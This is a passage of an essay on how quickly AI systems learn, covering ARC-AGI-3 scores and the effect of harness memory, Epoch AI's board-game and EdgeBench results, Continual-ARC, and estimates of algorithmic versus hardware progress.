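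ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) explains that each turn the agent sees one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured squares, along with its progress and the inputs it may use, such as arrows, clicks or undo. Nobody tells it what the objects are, what the inputs do or what completes a level. In the game FT09, for example, it must work out that small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 "semi-private" games that ARC Prize uses for its own tests, and 55 private games for competitions.

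The score depends on the number of actions. On each completed level the agent earns

s = (h / a)<sup>2</sup>

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the agent took. The test's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the example of an agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 and so scores 1%. The most a level can earn is 115%. Later levels count for more, so an agent that clears the first five levels of a six-level game at human efficiency gets 71% for the game.

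ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines the baseline for each level as the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. Someone who takes twice that many actions earns only 25%, and someone who gives up earns nothing, so a typical person scores well below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the logs of the human games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

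ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", which is very close to human-level learning. The number of actions a system takes directly measures its sample efficiency.

### From under 1% to 100%

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that when ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best verified score by a leading model on its semi-private games was 0.51%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which still scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July.

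In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a new one, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three more models had results on one or both harnesses by December.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, March | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | |
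| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

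The model's notes give some idea of how it manages this. Astra made up a compact notation for each game. In a game with extending arms, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", and in another it tracked its turn number, position and direction. In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote a small library for a maze game with guards, including a path finder, a model of the patrols and a script that compared its predictions with the screen. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, found this vindicating. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he adds that nobody outside the company knows much about how the system works, and that the key question is how robust the ability is.

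These results are the best evidence so far against the claim that machines need far more experience than people. In Patel's comparisons of language and driving, machines needed thousands of times more experience, whereas here a machine needed about half as many actions as people did. However, ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and it does not call Astra an AGI. Keeping the games hidden prevents a model from memorising them, but a company could still train on many similar ones. This would be easy enough, since *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) presents software that generates fresh levels for its own version of the test. If OpenAI did something like this, part of Astra's skill comes from expensive prior training, and Chollet wanted his tests to avoid confusing that with the ability to learn.

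Astra also used far more computing per game than a brain. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Like the Atari programs that rehearse in a world model, Astra used more computation to learn from less experience.

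### The same model with a better memory

The two harnesses give the same model the same games and change only what it remembers, so comparing them amounts to a natural experiment. Lencevicius (2026) describes the difference in *When the harness decides success*. On every turn, the Standard harness sends the model a plain-text record of past screens and its own visible replies, but not the private reasoning behind those replies. It also prompts the model to put anything worth keeping into its next reply. When the record passes 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest turns. The Provider Adapter also sends the private reasoning, and it replaces old turns with a summary instead of deleting them, which developers call *compaction*.

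In July, OpenAI tried to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, reports that the model could see its past moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every action. Turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra showed the same effect at every level of reasoning effort.

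| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, more computing per move helped a lot, presumably because the model could reconstruct some of what it had lost. It made little difference with the Provider Adapter. In this case, extra computing only partly made up for poor memory. A model with no extra reasoning and a good memory beat one with maximum reasoning and a poor memory by 34 points, and its run cost slightly less.

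Lencevicius, an engineer at Microsoft, tested which part of the memory matters. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model, had to use a fact from much earlier in a short text episode. With the full record, it succeeded 200 times out of 200. When the harness deleted old turns, the model still succeeded every time if it could look the fact up again, but only 15 times out of 200, about the rate of guessing, if it couldn't. A small Claude model showed the same pattern, except that it didn't guess when it couldn't look the fact up, and scored zero.

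ARC-AGI-3 has many facts of this second kind, since no screen displays the rules and players work them out during the game. Lencevicius then ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games, changing one component of the harness at a time.

| What the harness did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Invited notes and deleted old turns (Standard) | 9.2 |
| Invited notes and summarised old turns | 63.1 |
| Summarised old turns, without inviting notes | 36.3 |
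| Summarised old turns and sent back the reasoning (Provider Adapter) | 71.8 |

Summarising instead of deleting closed most of the gap, and any developer could do it without a provider's special features. The exact shares are uncertain because there was only one counted run for each game and setup, two runs of the same setup on FT09 scored 58 and 18, and Lencevicius had picked games with a large published gap.

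ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness is fair. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down, and it likes testing every company's model under identical conditions. OpenAI replies that nobody uses its models that way. For a comparison with people, OpenAI has the better argument, because the human testers kept their thoughts from one move to the next, and a person who forgot their plan after every action would also play badly.

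### What the harness adds and what the model brings

More elaborate harnesses also give the model a method. Schema, a system by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened, and use the program to plan. With Schema and unchanged parameters, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. These scores are slightly inflated because the team reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score.

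NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from a baseline of 30% to 100%, completing all 183 public levels. AVO gives the model tools and a persistent memory, and a supervisor steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA built AVO to optimise software and changed only the tools and the scoring for the games. Models tend to do worse on the hidden games than on the public ones, so if the 30% comes from a hidden set, the true gain is smaller.

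Developers could also study the public games for months, and the strongest models get nearly the maximum score on them in several harnesses. *Memento 3* (2026) therefore argues that finishing the public set cannot show how much any one design contributes.

A harness can store what the model has worked out and tell it to test its guesses, but the model still has to work out from a changed screen that the small tiles control the large ones. The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra illustrate this. At maximum effort, with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and Astra scored 98.6% on the semi-private ones. Sol had done worse on the semi-private games, so the comparison, if anything, understates Astra's lead. Yet Sol reached 95% with Schema, so it could already work out most of these rules if something kept it to a good procedure. Astra may be better because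 it follows such a procedure without being made to.

This result supports both sides of the argument about hardware. Changing the harness, which is part of the learning technique, tripled a score while the chips and parameters stayed the same. That fits the claim that hardware alone does not decide how well a system learns. But a simple change was enough, as it was when Kim's team trained on limited text. It consisted of two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products.

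### What teams did with limited hardware

ARC Prize's competitions limit hardware, so their results come closer to showing the effect of technique alone. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private tasks. In 2025 the winning team reached 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In results released on 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85%, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, far above the average person. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, also offline and on limited hardware.

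*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems. It uses an open model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on small processors. For ARC-AGI-3, the agent tests a guess about the rules with a short burst of actions, then records confirmed rules, discarded guesses and useful scripts in files. No part of the system is trained on the test games. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with one processor in nine hours. Frieder attributes the result to many small improvements in how the system was designed, run and trained, rather than to any single one.

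A near-fourfold rise in a year under tight limits comes mostly from better technique and much better open models to start from, rather than from contestants having more hardware. Pretraining those models, however, took a great deal of compute.

Systems that start without pretraining avoid this problem. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles in an hour and a half, using one gaming card. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger used no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program searches for the shortest set of instructions that reproduces the worked pairs, much as in Solomonoff's theory, and uses built-in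 pattern detectors to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks for $0.000035 each. A good prior can therefore achieve a surprising amount with almost no compute, but the highest scores still came from large pretrained models.

### A board game played thirty times

ARC-AGI-3 games are short. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested whether models improve over many hours at a more complicated game, Earthborne Rangers. It is an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness, and its opening segment takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the rulebook, a card database and a map, let them play the segment up to 30 times, and encouraged them to keep notes.

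In July, the models' scores stayed flat over thirty plays, far below the 20 of 21 objectives that an expert reached. Most of their trouble came from fatigue, a penalty that removes cards from the player's deck and so shortens each day. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and random play loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1. They also kept choosing the same few decks, although most of the plays were free practice and the best deck can score perhaps twice as much as the worst. A strategy guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

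The result did not last, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. In the summer Epoch AI paid 15 people to learn the game under nearly the same conditions, and 13 finished. Since GPT-6 Astra came out, leading models have averaged above the median person and occasionally matched the best. Part of Astra's jump came from one card that lets a player avoid most of the fatigue and travel problems, a trick the best human player had also found. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure general learning, after checking that the ban made little difference to several other leading models.

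A high score could still reflect a better start rather than learning, so Epoch AI also compares runs of ten plays with runs of only two to measure how much the extra practice helps. In July, the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra plays in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. The models keep what they learn only in their notes and the harness's summaries, so they have become better at recording useful information.

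An outside audit concluded that the test "may measure continual learning" but probably limits the models' performance. Epoch AI accepts part of that criticism. Scores depend heavily on how often the harness summarises the record. Summarising earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 12. The July result therefore depended partly on the setup, as in ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI had rightly cautioned at the time that there might be a simple way to get better play.

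### Learning on day-long jobs

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the research group ByteDance Seed, tests agents on realistic work instead of games. Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, large software projects, machine-checked proofs and office documents, and human experts took an average of 57 hours per task. An agent works for at least 12 hours. It can test its work locally without limit, and it can submit a version to a hidden judge and receive a score or some diagnostic feedback.

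Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far follows a simple curve:

S(t) = S<sub>max</sub> / (1 + (t<sub>mid</sub> / t)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is the time spent, S<sub>max</sub> is the score the model would eventually approach, t<sub>mid</sub> is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β sets how abruptly it improves. With β = 1, a model that reaches half of S<sub>max</sub> in two hours reaches three quarters of it after six hours. The formula fitted the 12-hour score curves of five models almost perfectly, and a fit to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest to within a point.

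The researchers compared generations of models on 18 tasks where all the models started with similar scores, and defined learning speed as the gain over two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Among the leading models, it doubled about every three months.

Some of this improvement comes from repeated attempts rather than learning, because a best-so-far score never falls and an agent that keeps trying will sometimes get lucky. The researchers tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous 12-hour run averaged 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs, each starting from scratch, averaged 36.1. Carrying over experience therefore added about seven points. That is a low estimate of what the agent learned, since it also learned within each two-hour run, but much of the final score did not depend on accumulating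 experience for longer than two hours.

Even when two models' first drafts score equally poorly, one may know much better what to try next because of its training. The three-month doubling therefore probably reflects both faster learning and better background knowledge, and it is based on seven months of releases.

Opus 4.8 gained nothing from 30 plays of the board game Earthborne Rangers, but it plainly gained from experience on EdgeBench. The most likely reason is the feedback. EdgeBench's agents keep their working files and can find out which part of a result is wrong. In one run, GPT-5.5 was reconstructing the first detection of gravitational waves, and only 27 of its 224 submissions noticeably improved the score. But the judge scored each part separately, so the agent could see that its model of the colliding objects was weak, and it spent an hour working on that model, with large gains.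 A player who ends a day in Earthborne Rangers with a low score gets much less help in working out why.

### What AI mathematics shows

GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture when OpenAI was trying to understand its score on simple video games. The conjecture says that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, some collection of loops passes along every link exactly twice. Even with its memory repaired, the same model scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester on the games. A model can therefore do frontier mathematics without being quick to learn something simple.

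Since then, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the pattern of the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. OpenAI has a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid pushed by an outside force. No model could have found either proof in its training text, because neither had been written before.

This rules out the simplest version of the view that these systems only recognise patterns, because similarity to old cases is not enough to produce a long argument that one bad step would invalidate. It does not rule out a looser version. Case and Danger divide thinking into intuition, which they regard as pattern matching, and problem-solving, which they regard as search. A language model that has read a great deal of mathematics can suggest steps that resemble ones that worked before, and search and checking then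 remove those that fail. Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well because a proof is either right or wrong and a machine can often check it. Marcus expects the new models to do best in fields like this and to struggle with open-ended work.

The proofs are evidence of performance but provide little evidence about sample efficiency, because a mathematician reads a tiny fraction of the mathematics in a model's training data.

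Some people place the limit of machine ability elsewhere, between solving a problem and creating the concepts that make it worth posing. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team regards the 2026 results as a sign that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, will be about the "invention gap", meaning tasks that need new ideas, not just known ones. The Riemann hypothesis came with a precise statement, a clear standard of success and more than a century of definitions to build on. On this view, the people who supplied those did the work that machines still can't do.

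The distinction between solving problems and inventing concepts is reasonable but less sharp than it sounds. Mathematicians have often invented concepts to solve problems that others had stated. Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group while working out which equations can be solved by radicals, and Ernst Kummer introduced "ideal numbers" while trying to repair arithmetic that failed in new number systems. If solving and inventing are so closely linked in people, it would be odd if a system could do a great deal of one and none of the other.

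There is also some direct evidence that models form concepts. Astra made up its own notation for rotating hubs and extending arms, and a different notation for each game. These are small concepts, useful for an hour. ARC Prize considers forming them a bar that Astra has cleared, and is building a test of invention as the next one. The number of mathematics preprints that credit AI with a substantial contribution suggests a broader ability to form concepts, since most of those papers are ordinary research rather than attempts to solve famous problems.

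Nobody can yet point to a concept from a model that people elsewhere have adopted because it made their own work easier. The field judges concepts by this kind of adoption, which usually takes years, so the lack of an example in late 2026 is weak evidence either way. ARC Prize hopes to release its test in the first quarter of 2027.

### Learning that outlasts the session

GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% measures what a model can learn within a single game. Playing the game does not change the model's parameters. Continual-ARC, a test by Lenton and colleagues, measures how much a model retains when it meets the same kind of puzzle again.

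It takes 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1 and serves 200 puzzles, with each rule returning eight times on a new grid, often after a long gap. The learner pays one point for each worked example it asks for and for each wrong answer, and an unsolved puzzle costs the full 16. It may keep anything it likes between puzzles, including notes, programs or changes to its parameters. Afterwards the researchers freeze it and test it on new grids for the 25 old rules, and on 100 rules it has never met. They compare what it spends with what the same system spends if they wipe its memory before every puzzle:

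saving = (U<sub>0</sub> − U) / U<sub>0</sub>

where U<sub>0</sub> is the spending with the memory wiped and U is the spending with the memory kept.

| Learner | Saving on old rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, keeping notes in an agent harness | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, automatically shown its old examples | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, storing one tested program per rule | 65% | 3% |
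| GLM-5.3 Flash, with expert instructions on what to store | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with parameters trained on GLM's play | 57% | 29% |

Without explicit instructions, the agents mostly failed to remember anything useful. A harness that replays old examples did better than harnesses designed for memory, and this also held when GPT-6 Luna ran in three of them. For example, GLM had written down a rule for every task, but its harness showed it only six entries at a time and chose them before the next task was known, so the model saw the right rule on 40 of 154 returns. When told to write a program, test it, save it and reuse it, agents in the same harnesses remembered well.

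Training the parameters helped on new rules, but notes and programs brought no measurable benefit, even though the old and new puzzles draw on the same basic operations. Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in its harness before training and about 50 after it. Some of the gain came from learning to use the harness, but the trained model also did better than an untrained copy with expert instructions, which solved at most 33. When the system learned from two users at once, with 50 rules between them, the saving on new rules rose to 40%. Learning from four users brought no further saving.

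This is a small example of the difference between remembering a solution and getting better at a kind of problem, and only changes to the parameters achieved the second. However, the method depended on a stronger model, which read expert instructions and which Qwen copied. The researchers' attempts to train Qwen without a teacher failed, and most of their runs used small models on the easiest version of the test. In Epoch AI's board game, models as weak as those of July gained nothing from their notes, but stronger models three months later did benefit. Better models may therefore close part of this gap without any change to how they store what they learn.

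## Where past progress came from, and whether compute will find the missing technique

New models and better harnesses together raised the ARC-AGI-3 scores, and AI's progress since 2012 also had several causes. Researchers have tried to work out the separate contributions of more compute, better algorithms and better data.

Where past progress came from matters for reading B, that more compute with today's technique will not reach human-level learning, because it indicates how much technique had to change in the past. It matters even more for reading C, that compute will not bring about the missing technique either, because finding those past changes may have depended on hardware.

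### Holding the result constant

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that compared gains from better hardware with gains from better programs. It used SAT solvers, which search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Researchers ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better programs helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

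Nobody can train a 2026 language model on 2012 hardware, so AI researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much compute it takes to reach a fixed result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 started the current wave of neural networks. They retrained later networks and recorded how much compute each used before it matched AlexNet. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which means the requirement had halved every 16 months. Moore's law would have made chips only 11 times as efficient over the same period.

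Most of that gain was a kind of faster learning. The 2019 network needed 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures than AlexNet, and each pass took half the compute. But it still used the same collection of more than a million labelled photographs, so it did not learn from fewer examples.

The method also misses the largest steps, as Hernandez and Brown point out, because it starts counting only once somebody has reached the level in question. Scaling up DeepMind's first Atari program until it played the board game Go as well as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, could have taken a thousand or more times as much compute as AlphaGo used. A measure that begins with AlphaGo leaves out the new technique that made AlphaGo possible.

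### Multiplying compute by efficiency

Hernandez and Brown then combined the two trends. The largest training runs of 2018 used about 300,000 times as much compute as those of 2012, and algorithms had become 25 times as efficient. Matching the 2018 results with 2012 methods would therefore have taken about 7.5 million (300,000 × 25) times the 2012 compute. Researchers call the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency *effective compute*.

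Because the two factors multiply, counting doublings is the fair way to compare them. The 300,000-fold increase in physical compute is about 18 doublings and the 25-fold increase is about 4.6, so physical compute accounts for roughly 80% of the growth.

Ho and colleagues made a similar estimate for language models. They collected more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same Wikipedia and newspaper text, and fitted the Chinchilla formula with one change. They assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as a larger network and more text:

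L = E + A / (N × e<sup>gt</sup>)<sup>a</sup> + B / (D × e<sup>ht</sup>)<sup>b</sup>

Here *t* is the number of years since a starting date, and *g* and *h* are the yearly rates at which algorithms get more out of each parameter and each token. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years. The fitted halving time was 8.4 months, with a likely range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a million times.

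Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind do the same calculation by year, but split the growth in physical compute into two parts. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, and developers spend about 2.5 times as much money. Better algorithms contribute another factor of 3. Multiplying the three factors gives 11.25, which they round down to 10.

| Period | Physical compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Share of doublings from physical compute |
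|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest experiments, 2012 to 2018 | 300,000× | 25× | 7.5 million× | 80% |
| Language models, 2014 to 2023 | 1 million× | 22,000× | 22 billion× | 58% |
| Genewein and colleagues, per year | 3.75× | 3× | 11.25× | 55% |

By this count, compute accounted for more than half of the progress, which supports the hardware forecasters' view. But most of the extra compute came from increased spending. The old forecasts extended the trend in chips per dollar, which accounts for only about a sixth of the doublings in Genewein's sum.

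Ho's team also measured the shares with Shapley values, which average how much each factor adds over every order in which the factors could have come. Scaling explained between 60% and 95% of the improvement in prediction, depending on which two models they compared. It accounted for about 59% of the progress from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, and about 87% from a 2018 transformer to Gopher in 2021. Ho's team found no sign that algorithms were improving more slowly, so algorithms had a smaller share in the later period because budgets grew so fast.

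### Newer and less certain estimates

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is now that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, counting the training that follows pretraining. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower range of twofold to sixfold, and puts yearly growth at about 5 times for compute and 2.5 times for data.

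Other estimates vary just as widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale and looks for new models that match older ones with less training compute. Aaron Scher drew similar trend lines in 2025, and Parker Whitfill and two colleagues fitted a statistical model.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7× | |
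| Ho and colleagues | pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | mostly pretraining | 3× | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | mostly pretraining | 6× | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | mostly pretraining | 20× | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | all training | 10× | 2 to 50 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised the same month, puts more weight on the agreement between estimates, noting that three separate sources, including Ho's 2024 study and a guess by Dario Amodei, give halving times of six to eight months. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho has since moved to a much faster estimate.

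Part of the trouble is poor data, since companies rarely publish their training compute and tests go out of date quickly. Comparing just two models can therefore produce an absurd trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute, which would imply a yearly gain of 5<sup>12</sup>, or 244 million times. Ho's 2024 formula also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill objected that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating.

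Ho also finds the fast estimates hard to reconcile with the models themselves. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient. Yet the two networks look fairly similar. He sees two explanations, and both change what the historical record implies about hardware.

### Gains that need scale

The first explanation is that some improvements help only in large training runs. In small experiments, Gundlach's team found the transformer 77 times ahead of the older LSTM at 2017 levels of compute. They then extended their curves to 2023 levels and could account for a total gain of about 3,360 times. Moving from the LSTM to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, moving from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else together contributed a factor of about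 2.6. Measured in doublings, the first two changes account for 88% of the gain.

For small runs of around 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, however, the same improvements may give only about a twentyfold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

If this is right, multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency counts some of the hardware twice, because efficiency grows with the hardware. The measured speed of progress then also depends on which model is the baseline. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, transformers that use only part of their network for each token. As these models grow, their efficiency relative to the LSTM rises by about 63% every year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

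The experiments stopped below 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and Gundlach's team extrapolated the results to about 10<sup>22</sup>, so the exact shares are uncertain. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic but gives the argument a good deal of weight. The argument fits what developers report. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Other ideas work only at larger scale. Training models to reason, for example, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

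This is the most direct historical evidence against reading C. If a technique shows its value only in a large run, people without the hardware for one may test it, see little benefit and drop it. Gundlach's team concludes that limits on compute would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

The transformer partly counts against the idea that finding new techniques takes a lot of compute. Its designers at Google trained their large version in three and a half days on eight graphics processors in 2017, and it beat the best translation systems of the time. Finding the idea took little compute by the standards of any large company, though learning how much better than its rivals the transformer would become took a great deal.

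### Better data

Ho's second explanation is that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models using combinations of the two, with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per model, and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

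Six years of better training text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better training recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 collection came from the whole web, and its makers trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, but multiplying them overstates the combined gain. Both changes together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while 12.0 × 3.7 is about 44. The result also comes from tiny models. Grok 4's training run used about fifty million times as much compute as their largest. Carefully chosen text helps small networks a lot because they have little capacity, whereas a very large network can learn what is useful even from poor text. Patel and Han add that work on model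 design mainly helped by making huge training runs possible, keeping them stable and within memory, which their measure does not count.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues for the same conclusion from the way companies work, but sees signs that algorithms have begun to matter more. Reinforcement learning on language models, for example, needed both new methods and pretrained models good enough to find some right answers by chance, since a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

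None of this supports a forecast based only on the number of chips. The kind of experience a system gets is part of its learning technique, so selecting better web pages changes the technique, even if it involves no new mathematics. People also wrote those pages, and selecting from the same web can't keep producing improvements forever.

A larger limitation of all these estimates is that they measure the compute needed to reach a given score, not the number of examples a trained model needs to learn a new skill. The closest historical record of the latter is a 2021 study by Florian Dorner, which Ho and colleagues cite. Dorner measured how much practice reinforcement learning programs needed to reach a fixed level in Atari games and simulated robot tasks, and found that sample efficiency had doubled every 5 to 18 months. The gains came largely from changes in technique, such as reusing old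 experience and learning a model of the game. At that pace, a program that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person would match the person in 4 to 15 years. This is a rough estimate from a narrow field, but programs that learn such models have since beaten the human score on many Atari games after two hours of play.

### The Bitter Lesson and the reply

People often cite Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, published in March 2019, as the case for hardware. It describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers first built human knowledge of the subject into their programs, which satisfied the researchers and helped for a while but eventually held the programs back. General methods that could use more and more compute then overtook those programs, as when massive search beat Kasparov at chess.

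In "The Bitter Lesson," Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as compute grows. He advises researchers to build in those methods and leave out their own ideas about the subject. This is advice about which technique to choose, given that compute will keep getting cheaper, and not a claim that hardware is enough.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity was necessary every time and had only moved to a different part of the work. Engineers gave the convolutional network its prior about where objects can appear, and he thought that leaving the network to learn this would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the training regime and label the data, which in his view builds in knowledge just as surely as writing it into the program. Even so, the results were brittle.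 One network read a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, because it had not learned that stop signs are red. Brooks added that people need a handful of examples where these networks need up to billions, and concluded that something was missing.

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied a transformer to pictures with almost none of the assumptions built into convolutional networks. It did somewhat worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but better when trained on up to 300 million. Sutton was therefore right that a general method can learn what engineers used to build in, but it needed far more examples to do so. That hardly matters to someone who wants performance and has the pictures, but it is the main problem for human-level learning, which has to work from few examples.

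Brooks's warnings about hardware have held up less well. He expected the slowing of Moore's law to make Sutton's approach impractical, but compute kept growing severalfold each year because companies spent more and used more chips at once. His main point does fit the record, because the two changes that account for most of Gundlach's total, and the filters that improved the text, came from researchers who had an idea and tested it.

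Sutton, the best-known advocate of compute, does not think scaling up language models will be enough. In the 2026 interview that Sequoia Capital published, he put them at roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is a figure of speech rather than a measurement. He also called synthetic data, meaning training material that models write, "a big mistake". His reason is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system has to keep correcting its approximations from its own experience. The company he co-founded is aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that learns continually on 20 watts, about what a brain uses. He therefore accepts reading B for language models and thinks the missing part is a technique.

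### Agents that search for techniques

In 2019, Brooks could assume that the ingenuity had to come from humans. Companies now run AI agents that write code, launch experiments and interpret the results, so they can use compute directly to look for better techniques. If the agents are good enough, reading C is wrong.

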